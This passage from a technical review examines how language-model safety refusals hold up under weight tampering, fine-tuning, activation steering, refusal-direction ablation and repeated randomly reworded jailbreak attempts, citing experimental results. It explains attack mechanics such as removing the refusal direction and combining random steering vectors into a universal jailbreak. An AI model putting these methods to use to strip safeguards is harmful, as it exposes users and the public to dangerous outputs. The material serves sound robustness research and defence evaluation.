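This is direct evidence of anisotropy, meaning that sensitivity depends strongly on direction. Yang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They argue that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction endangers safety, citing the harmful directions' average cosine with it of only 0.0006. But almost every direction in such a large space is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, so being perpendicular cannot distinguish the harmful ones. The random directions they tested had an average cosine of 0.0085, also within half a degree of a right angle, and models tolerate a great deal of movement in random directions.

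Their defence based on this idea still works well. It penalises any part of a weight update at right angles to the alignment direction. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify news stories, using data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful, the penalty cut the share of harmful replies from 17.6% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy. Since the penalty covers nearly every direction, it may work partly by keeping the weights close to where they started. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Lisa, an earlier defence that also limits how far the weights drift, left the rate at 16.8%. The penalty protects a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

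Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used VISAGE to judge a repair. They fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, which weakened the refusals, and then adjusted the weights to make harmful replies less likely. To protect other skills, they used the curvature of the loss on harmless data to choose changes that would affect it little. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and two existing defences on Qwen2.5-7B:

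| Method | Harmful replies | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware repair | 1.5% | 56.1 |

SaLoRA and the curvature-aware repair produce similarly few harmful replies, but the score distinguishes them because the repaired model keeps many more of its refusals under noise. Bach and colleagues infer that the repaired model is also more robust to "adaptation", meaning further training, but their experiment does not support this because they did not fine-tune the repaired model again. They tested robustness only with weight noise and with prewritten openings to the reply. The prewritten openings still succeeded 63.0% of the time on a repaired Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% on the original model.

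A basin map can also show how thoroughly an attack has worked. *HarmRLVR* (2025) mapped a model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful replies. The original model complied with 2.5% of harmful requests and had a deep, wide basin. After the attack, compliance was high at every noise level, so small random changes to the weights did not restore the refusals. The map of the original model did not reveal its vulnerability to this attack.

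### Tampering as a test

Testers can find out what fine-tuning does to a model by fine-tuning it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose making this a regular part of safety evaluation. Their tampering attacks change a model's weights or activations to bring back behaviour that its developers have suppressed. They note that Meta reportedly did not try such attacks before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3, although anyone can download the weights.

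Most of their experiments concern unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 0.25. They then tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which included pruning (setting some weights to zero) and several forms of fine-tuning. The table shows results for the original model and four of the methods.

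| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect under prompt attacks, but tampering recovered nearly all of the suppressed knowledge. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering and could undo the leading methods within 16 training steps. Only TAR resisted, but it left the model barely able to write a sentence and cut its conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12, so TAR is a poor example of robustness.

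Testers can also learn from tampering with a model whose weights will stay private. Unlearned models that were more vulnerable to tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than the best prompt attack did. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using the result of a fine-tuning attack as a cautious estimate of what prompts not yet invented might achieve. The pattern is not guaranteed to hold, but it is based on comparisons between attacks across dozens of models, a kind of evidence that VISAGE lacks.

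Like any attack, tampering gives only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, so a useful report has to state the data and number of steps used, and how well the model still works afterwards.

### Pruning, rounding and bit errors

Fine-tuning is not the only weight change for which size is a poor guide to effect. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, pruned the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. An existing pruning method moved the weights a distance of 464 and lowered the model's score on the dangerous questions from 0.583 to 0.515. Their own method moved them slightly less, 443, but chose weights that matter more for the dangerous material than for other text, and lowered the score to 0.429. (It was not free, since general knowledge fell from 0.788 to 0.668.)

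The study also tested whether the distance between the original and the unlearned model predicts how well the unlearning survives further training. Across 24 smaller unlearned models, excluding those made with the study's own method, the rank correlation between distance and recovered knowledge was −0.10. A correlation of −1 would mean that models farther from the original always recovered less knowledge. For a measure of which weights had changed, the correlation with recovered knowledge was −0.74.

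Kaya's sign-reversal test showed that rounding error also has a direction, so a developer who wants to know how a 4-bit copy behaves should test that copy.

The size of bit errors should instead be measured by the number of bits that change. A model with 7 billion 4-bit weights has 28 billion bits. If one bit were critical to its refusals, a single random error would have a 1 in 28 billion chance of hitting it, while an attacker who could choose which bit to change would hit it every time.

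Random errors can still be severe, because some bits affect a weight's value far more than others. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies a typical weight by 2¹²⁸, and one random flip in sixteen lands on that bit. A weight that large is more likely to ruin the model's output than to make it comply with harmful requests, so a test on random bit errors should count broken replies separately from harmful ones. Deliberate faults can do more selective damage. *Aligned but Fragile* cites an experiment in which faults injected into a quantized model weakened its safety alignment.

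For some hardware, the threat is random corruption, so an average is the right measure of robustness. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) considers future low-power chips that may store weights imprecisely. Nobody chooses the errors in such a chip, so a model only needs to cope with nearly all of them. The paper compares sharpness-aware minimization with training on randomly perturbed weights, and tests both against several kinds of random corruption. With either method, strong perturbations made training difficult because the gradients shrank towards zero. Adjusting the perturbation strength during training helped.

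### Sharpness as a predictor

Researchers call a model sharp if its loss rises steeply when its weights change, and flat if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues' definition of a basin resembles an average-case measure of flatness that Andriushchenko and colleagues used in 2023. Their claim that noise tolerance predicts resistance to forgetting is based on six small GPT-2 models trained with different methods or settings, and readers can check it directly against the published figures.

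The six models' ranking by loss under the strongest noise has a rank correlation with their ranking by loss after the longest fine-tuning run of about 0.5 for mathematics and for code, and 0.6 for web text. Much of this correlation comes from the noise-trained GO model, which ranked first on every list. Among the other five models, the correlation is 0.1 for mathematics and for code, and 0.3 for web text. These results suggest that GO reduces forgetting, but they don't show that noise tolerance predicts forgetting in general, and six models are too few to settle the question.

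A developer who is worried about harmful fine-tuning can train against that directly. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence that replaces random noise with a simulated attack. At each training step, it computes the gradient g of the loss on harmful replies and takes a short step of length ε in the direction that makes those replies more likely:

θ̃ = θ − ε × g / ‖g‖.

The defence then computes the same gradient at θ̃, written g̃. The difference g − g̃ reflects how much progress a small harmful step makes from the current weights. The defence adds a multiple of this difference to the ordinary safety gradient, which steers the model towards weights from which harmful training progresses more slowly.

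The method resembles sharpness-aware minimization, except that the simulated step makes harmful replies more likely instead of making the model worse in general. It covers a direction that random noise would almost never produce, but only for one short step on the developer's own harmful examples. An attacker can use other examples and take as many steps as they like, so the defence still needs testing against longer fine-tuning runs on data the developer did not choose.

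## Activations: random noise, steering and sensitive directions

Steering, which changes a model's activations and leaves its weights alone, adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv.

The later layers work from h′ instead of h. Most steering has a harmless purpose, such as making a model more honest or changing its tone. Contrastive activation addition, a common way to compute v, takes pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest and subtracts the average activation for one side from the average for the other.

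### The refusal direction

The same subtraction yields a direction for refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues took the average activation on harmful requests, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and found that refusal depends largely on this single direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use the method as their starting point. Adding the direction makes a model refuse. To suppress refusals, an attacker removes the part of each activation that lies along it:

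h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The model keeps most of its other abilities. Finding r̂ takes two averages and a subtraction, so an attacker with access to the activations needs no elaborate search.

Later researchers found that refusal involves more than one direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite 2025 work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found several orthogonal refusal directions, and Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction alongside weaker ones.

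Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this concentration to the wording of the training examples. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", every example pushes the activations in much the same direction. Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter in a set of vectors. For the first tokens of the refusals, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 4 if they are split evenly among four. In a model with about a billion weights, the stable rank was higher when the openings were more varied, and removing a single direction then suppressed fewer refusals. An attacker might still succeed by removing several directions.

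### Noise as long as the activation

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues found that random vectors often made aligned models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. This is surprising because a random vector should have only a small component along the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction is typically only 1/64.

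The experiment used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and added Gaussian noise at one layer before each new token, repeating the test for every layer. For comparison, it used vectors computed from the gradient, in the direction that made a harmful opening more likely. The table shows how often each kind of vector succeeded at its best layer, and how often it succeeded at one or more layers.

| Model | Random, best layer | Gradient, best layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
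|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

One reason for the high random rates is the size of the noise. Gu and colleagues describe the shifts as minor, but they rescale the noise so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the activation. A vector's length (its L2 norm) depends only on the number of entries and their mean and standard deviation, so the noise is exactly as long as the activation. If the mean is close to zero, the noise is also nearly at right angles to the activation, and adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

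The other reason is that the test includes a search. The direction is random, but the layer is the most vulnerable of 28 in Qwen or 32 in Llama, which makes the best-layer figure a partial worst case. The any-layer figure goes further, since a request counts as broken if noise succeeds at a single layer. If layers failed independently, a success rate of 8% at each would be enough to produce Qwen's 89%, and 10% would produce Llama's 96%. (Successes actually overlap between layers, so the true average per layer must be higher than that.)

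The any-layer figures also depend heavily on the judge, which agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of replies. Gu and colleagues do not say how many of its errors were refusals counted as successes. If the judge misclassified 5% of refusals this way, independently at each layer, the any-layer success rate across 28 layers would be 76% even if the model never complied.

The best-layer rates are better evidence, though they vary with the noise drawn. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three random seeds gave 42%, 56% and 65%, so a tester who reports one draw as the average could be off by 10 points or more. Even the highest rate is well below the 82% for gradient vectors, but none of the three supports the claim that random activation noise of this size is harmless.

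### A thousand directions at one layer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, ran something closer to a plain average-case test. They used one fixed layer in the middle of each model, drew 1,000 random directions and tried each on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models refused. The vectors were 0.75 times as long as the average activation for Llama-3.1-8B and half as long for Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama, adding these vectors lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by less than one percentage point.

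Llama complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. Compliance varied widely by subject. Llama complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content.

Llama's 4.6% is about a tenth of the rate that Gu and colleagues found at its best layer. The shorter vectors probably explain only part of the difference. In a separate test with a single request about making a bomb, Korznikov and colleagues got compliance up to 18% only when the noise was twice as long as the activation. The two groups also used different requests and judges, and Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent replies as safe. In human checks, 94% of the replies their judge flagged were harmful.

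Under the flat-boundary model, if noise in 4,096 dimensions crosses the boundary 4.6% of the time, the distance to the boundary is about 1.68/64 of the noise's length. An attacker who knew the right direction could therefore cross it with a vector only about 2.6% as long as the noise. This is only a rough illustration, because real boundaries between refusal and compliance are unlikely to be flat, and requests differ.

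The same experiment also shows why it matters whether one perturbation applies to all requests. Korznikov and colleagues repeated it with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions, most of which have a recognisable meaning. With these vectors, Llama also gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests on average, although the vectors were applied at a different layer. But 817 of the 1,000 vectors broke at least one refusal, so only 18% left every refusal intact.

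If requests had failed independently, about 99% of the vectors would have caused at least one to fail. The actual figure was lower because failures clustered, with some vectors doing much more harm than others. A vector's meaning did not indicate how harmful it would be. The most damaging ones included directions for "brand identity" and for listing options.

Random draws can also be used to build an attack. Korznikov and colleagues collected 20 random vectors that each broke the model's refusal of one particular request. They combined these into a single vector that also broke refusal on many requests they had not used. The method needed no gradients, access to weights or harmful training data. At a success rate of 4.6%, collecting 20 such vectors takes about 435 draws. Each draw is an average-case test, but keeping only the successes turns the series into a search for a bad direction.

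### Sharp directions

Random vectors and attacks differ most when a model responds much more strongly in some directions than in others. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this for steering. They chose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "I" for a refusal that opens with "I can't", and defined the loss as

L(v) = −log p(token),

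averaged over prompts. They then estimated how L curves as the steering vector v changes. The directions with the strongest curvature are the sharp ones, and those with the weakest are flat.

The study covered three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, four behaviours and three layers per model, for 36 conditions in total. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest ranged from 50 to 3,727. These ratios depend partly on how long the estimation runs. In one case, quadrupling the number of steps raised the ratio from 766 to 1,488 because the longer run found flatter directions. The gap between an attack and random noise depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the mean, which these figures do not measure.

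Azizi and colleagues next took the part of each steering vector that lay along its 15 sharpest directions. This part held only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, though 15 random directions would have held about 0.4%. They rescaled it to a standard length and steered with it alone. Across all 36 conditions, it reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs. On Llama's refusals, the rate was 100% at every layer.

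The control weakens this result, because vectors built from random directions also reversed the behaviour on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. If random directions had no tendency either way, the rate should be near 50%, so either large disturbances of any kind lower the desired token's probability, or the models already favoured the other answer. Of the 36 rates for sharp directions, 19 are no higher than 86%. For refusal, the evidence that sharp directions have a special effect is strong in Qwen and Llama, where all the rates are at least 97%, but weak in Mistral, where they range from 61% to 72%.

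Stretching the sharp part to the original vector's full length can also change the result. A part with 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length has 10% to 22% of its length, so stretching makes it roughly 4.5 to 10 times stronger than it was in the original vector. The test shows what the sharp directions can do at that strength. Their effect in normal use needs a separate test.

Azizi and colleagues tested a steering vector that was meant to strengthen refusals but instead cut Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. When they removed only the vector's sharp part, it raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. A small component can therefore determine whether steering helps or harms, even though removing it hardly changes the vector's overall direction.

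The sharpest directions did not make the best jailbreaks, however. Azizi and colleagues subtracted refusal vectors from the activations of two models to make them comply with harmful requests:

| What they subtracted | Qwen: full compliance | Qwen: partial | Llama: full compliance | Llama: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| The whole vector | 56% | 12% | 2% | 31% |
| Only the sharp part | 2% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
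| Everything but the sharp part | 66% | 14% | 3% | 37% |

The sharp part made many of Qwen's replies incoherent and made Llama refuse everything. When Azizi and colleagues added the sharp part instead, the models refused 95% to 97% of a set of harmless questions, although adding it had appeared to weaken refusal on the first-token measure. The probability of one opening token is evidently a poor predictor of whether the full reply complies.

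The direction that changes a loss fastest may not produce the fluent, harmful answer an attacker wants. As with Chen and colleagues' worst direction in weight space, a useful worst-case test has to exclude perturbations that make the model incoherent.

### Random vectors as experimental controls

Many experiments on activations include random vectors to show that an effect comes from a vector's direction and not just its size. These experiments do not test robustness. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*.

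One study examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after a rewrite. For each failure, it took the difference between the model's activations on the two versions, at one component of one layer, as a correction. It then reran the rewritten question with this correction added, with random vectors of the same size, and with corrections from other questions that had the same correct letter.

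| Vector added | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Correction from the same question | 16 of 37 |
| Correction from another question, same letter | 10 of 148 |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

The random vectors show that not just any push of that size would be enough. The corrections from other questions show that most of the benefit did not come from a general push, such as one towards answer B. Hu and colleagues arrived at this component after an earlier version of the test showed no clear benefit, but they then kept the method fixed and confirmed it on 250 new questions before running the comparison in the table.

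Even the direction that corrected a failure was specific to its setting. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so under only one of four answer orderings, and Hu and colleagues computed a new correction for each ordering. They found no single vector that repairs failures generally.

Hu and colleagues tested whether random vectors could turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is difficult to do by accident. They did not test whether noise could make a right answer wrong, so the zero for random vectors does not measure robustness to noise. Measuring that would require starting from correct answers, choosing noise that resembles some real disturbance, and drawing enough of it to bound the failure rate. The 148 draws are also not independent, because they come from only 23 original questions.

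Noise used as a control has to be as long as the vector it is compared with, even if that length is unrealistic. When noise is used to test robustness, its size has to match the disturbance the tester expects, such as rounding error from low-precision arithmetic. Gu and colleagues' noise is a fair control for their gradient vectors, because they rescaled both the same way, but noise as long as the activation is a poor model of rounding error.

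### The safety cost of ordinary steering

Steering vectors that developers choose for harmless reasons are neither random nor adversarial. Like Kaya's rounding error, they may do harm even though nobody chose their direction for that purpose. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data to make a model more compliant, or to make it write in a set format, substantially increased the success of jailbreaks.

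Li and colleagues found that the damage often depends on a vector's overlap with the refusal direction. They steered six models towards traits such as self-awareness and sycophancy, then tested them with simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The rate rose when the vector pointed against the refusal direction and fell when it pointed along it. When the jailbreak told the model to begin with a set sentence, the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights.

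In Qwen2.5-7B, each change of 0.1 in the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction was associated with a change of about 12.5 points in the success rate per unit of steering strength. A random vector in that model's 3,584 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.017, which would correspond to only about 2 points under the same linear relationship. An average over random directions would therefore underestimate the risk from a vector that happens to overlap with the refusal direction.

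Overlap with the refusal direction does not fully explain why steering disrupts refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found cosines near zero between that direction and their most harmful autoencoder vectors, and concluded that those vectors disrupt refusal in some other way. Li and Kasneci tried to repair steering vectors by removing the part along the refusal direction, but this helped only a little. They then used optimisation to learn a different direction to remove, while limiting how much the repair could weaken the intended trait or cause refusals of harmless requests.

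The table gives attack success rates under steering towards three traits, with seven attack settings for each. Each cell shows the mean rate over all the combinations, followed by the highest.

| Steering | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5%, 43.5% | 9.0%, 20.6% | 1.5%, 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0%, 63.5% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 12.5%, 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6%, 61.4% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 10.8%, 51.4% |
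| Learned direction removed | 15.7%, 29.5% | 7.5%, 20.3% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

For Llama, removing the refusal direction slightly improved the mean but did not change the highest rate. A developer who looked only at the mean of 12.5% under the original vector would miss a combination of trait and attack that succeeds half the time. That is the highest rate among the settings Li and Kasneci tried, so a determined attacker may do better. The learned repair held up against three kinds of attack not used in the optimisation, including GCG.

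### Training against activation attacks

Developers can train a model to resist activation changes using random noise or perturbations found by search. Gu and colleagues used noise, fine-tuning models to give their original safe replies while random vectors disturbed the most fragile layers. They then blended the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to preserve other skills. The attack success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 36% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test set consists of random attacks that had previously succeeded, so these are gains in average-case robustness and don't show that the models resist vectors chosen using gradients.

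Latent adversarial training is the worst-case counterpart. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed, each step begins with a simulated attack. Projected gradient descent searches for a change δ to the activations that makes a chosen harmful reply as likely as possible:

minimise over δ: loss(harmful reply, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

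The training step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe reply despite δ. An older, untargeted version searches for any change that makes the safe reply less likely, without aiming at a particular harmful reply. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. They perturbed activations only at the prompt tokens, in four layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation in each layer.

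They tested the trained models with prompts instead of activation changes. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prewritten opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The last column shows latent adversarial training combined with a similar method that perturbs the vectors representing the input tokens, so the gain is not due to latent adversarial training alone. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The gain suggests that training against activation changes found by search also protects against jailbreak prompts. This makes sense because a prompt can affect the reply only through the activations it produces.

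Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the trained Llama model. The training also perturbs activations at only four layers, by at most ε, so a developer who relies on it should test the trained model with larger perturbations and at other layers.

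## Inputs: random rewording, repeated attempts and optimised prompts

A tester can change a weight or an activation by a thousandth of a unit, but the smallest possible edit to a prompt replaces, adds or removes one character or token. Such small edits can reverse the meaning, as when deleting three letters turns "disarm" into "arm". Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that edit distance, which counts these changes, fails to capture meaning. People or a judge model have to decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

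Text has no neutral equivalent of a random direction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 2 million variants that differ from it by one token. Most of them have an unrelated word in the middle of a sentence, which real users rarely write. To test realistic inputs, the tester has to choose a distribution over typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases or layouts.

### Typos, synonyms and shuffled words

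Typo tests measure whether a model can handle careless typing. Paraphrase tests measure whether it responds to a request's meaning regardless of the wording. Formatting tests change only the layout, such as the headings or separators around the same words. A paraphrase can accidentally make a harmful request harmless, so the tester has to check that the meaning has not changed before counting a different reply as a failure.

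*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of random change on 300 Wikipedia passages. The table gives the results for GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, at a rate of 30%. "Output changed" is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the original and altered passages, divided by the length of the longer continuation. The loss is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

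| Random change | Output changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Characters replaced | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Tokens replaced | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Words replaced | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Tokens shuffled | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Replacing characters does the most damage by one measure and replacing tokens by the other. The rates also aren't really comparable, because changing 5% of characters at random puts an error in about 23% of five-letter words, while changing 5% of words affects only those 5%.

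### Chosen and random substitutions at the same positions

Chan and colleagues also ran a matched comparison between random changes and an attack. For the attack, they chose at most 5% or 30% of the token positions at random, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements at each, and kept the replacement that raised the loss most. For the control, they put a random token at every position the attack had changed.

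| Model | 5%, chosen | 5%, random | 30%, chosen | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

In every comparison, the chosen tokens produced a higher loss than random ones and changed the output more, though the gap in output change was smaller. At the 5% rate, the change was 0.24 to 0.26 for chosen tokens and 0.18 for random ones. At 30%, it was 0.61 to 0.64 for chosen tokens and 0.57 or 0.58 for random ones. The loss may exaggerate the difference, because it seems to include the model's prediction error on the substituted tokens themselves, and an attack that maximises loss will favour tokens the model predicts poorly.

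For GPT-2, the attack raised the loss about one and a half times as much as random tokens did. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces predicts much larger gaps for images and activations, by factors of 50 or more. The gap for GPT-2 is smaller partly because a random token is already a large change, and because the attack had to use randomly chosen positions. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny step, so it is a poor predictor of what happens when one token replaces another. Most of the attack's advantage came from trying many candidates. When the shortlist held only the gradient's first choice, the loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens.

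None of these six models had refusals to lose, so the experiment measures damage to prediction and says nothing direct about safety.

### Harmless changes to a prompt

Average performance is often the right measure for ordinary users, because they don't search for the typo that would do the most harm to their question. Zhou and colleagues, whose certificates against random changes were discussed earlier, make the best case for improving average performance. They tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks, using 200 random variations of each prompt. The changes included new template layouts, invisible characters, markup and keyboard typos, all of which a human reader would ignore.

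Their correction removes the systematic shift that such changes cause. If M(x) is the score for prompt x and δ a random change, the shift is the difference between the mean of M(x + δ) and M(x). In the simplest version, the developer subtracts a constant b from every score:

M*(x) = M(x) − b.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and normally scores +1 when "yes" is right and −1 when "no" is right. If typos lower every score by about 1.5, the model answers "no" to nearly everything, and adding 1.5 to each score fixes this. If typos instead move both scores to zero, adding a constant cannot separate them. Zhou and colleagues saw both patterns, as well as tasks on which random changes improved the results.

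One of their certificates bounds the change in a single prompt's score, with probability at least 1 − φ, by

C + √(V/φ),

where C is the largest possible bias and V the variance of the change. With φ at 1%, the second term is ten standard deviations. The correction reduces only C, so it helps most when the bias is large compared with the scatter.

The correction doesn't require labelled answers or retraining the whole model. However, Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which random changes had already reduced performance by more than 1%, so their results describe only tasks that were sensitive to such changes. Improving the average also leaves the variation between layouts in place, which someone can exploit by trying 200 layouts and keeping the worst one.

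### From one try to ten thousand

Repeated attempts connect the average case to the worst case. If a model fails with probability p of 0.1% on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in n tries, from the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0.1% for one try, 63.2% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. With one try, the attacker's chance of success is the average failure rate. As n grows, it matters less how common failures are and more whether any exist, and in the limit the attacker reaches the worst case over every text the random process can produce. That may still be less severe than the worst case over all prompts, since random misspelling is very unlikely to turn a blunt request into a persuasive story.

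*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested repeated random rewording on the leading models of the time. For each of 159 requests, the researchers tried up to 10,000 random variations in spelling and capitalisation to get a harmful reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests on a single try, 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000. The researchers checked the flagged replies by hand, which matters because a judge assessing so many replies has many chances to err.

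When Hughes and colleagues tried 500 variations of each request on GPT-4o, they got harmful replies to 56% of requests, 22 times as many as when they repeated each request unchanged 500 times. But when they resent a prompt that had succeeded once, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. The search usually found prompts that made a harmful reply more likely, and success then also depended on chance in how the reply was sampled.

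### Requests differ in how easily they fail

The formula assumes that every request has the same p, which is rarely true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If p were 4.7% for every request, the formula would give 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

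The shortfall arises because some requests fail more easily than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 0.2% chance of failing on each try and the other half never fail. The average chance is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries now produce a failure on 43% of requests instead of 63%, and more tries can never raise that figure above 50%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the overall failure rate changes with the number of attempts, n, when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across requests. For any one request, the chance that all n attempts fail falls exponentially with n. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, however, the share of requests for which all n attempts fail is 1/(n + 1), which falls much more slowly. The requests with p close to zero determine the shape of the curve at large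 n.

This accounts for the pattern that Hughes and colleagues had found in their data, where A is the share of requests broken within n tries:

−log A = a × n^(−b).

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 100 and 10,000 tries, give a b of about 0.28, which would put the rate at 1,000 tries near 62%. Hughes and colleagues predicted final success rates from curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but they consistently underestimated the rates for models that ended with high ones.

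Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made do with 100 tries. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the values of p across requests. One of its parameters, α, then sets how fast the remaining requests give way:

share holding out at N = share holding out at n × (n/N)^α.

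If half the requests have not succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% will still not have succeeded after 1,000. With a single shared p, only 0.1% would remain. The paper's predictions for 1,000 tries had a mean error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations did worse than a rival attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

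*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the curve is not a true power law. In Biroli's model, requests that almost never succeed are less common than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly rises with the number of tries, and a power law fitted to a small budget will eventually understate the attacker's success. The model also separates the number of variations from the number of replies sampled for each. For example, if one variation in a hundred always works and the others never do, sampling a hundred replies to a single random variation succeeds 1% of the time, while sampling one reply to each of a hundred random variations succeeds 63% of the time.

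Biroli fitted this model to results from up to 100 variations and used it to predict those at 10,000. Most experiments added noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens instead of altering the text. Biroli set the noise level so that typical failure rates were between 1% and 5%. A check that altered characters in the text supported the same structure.

### When tries are not independent

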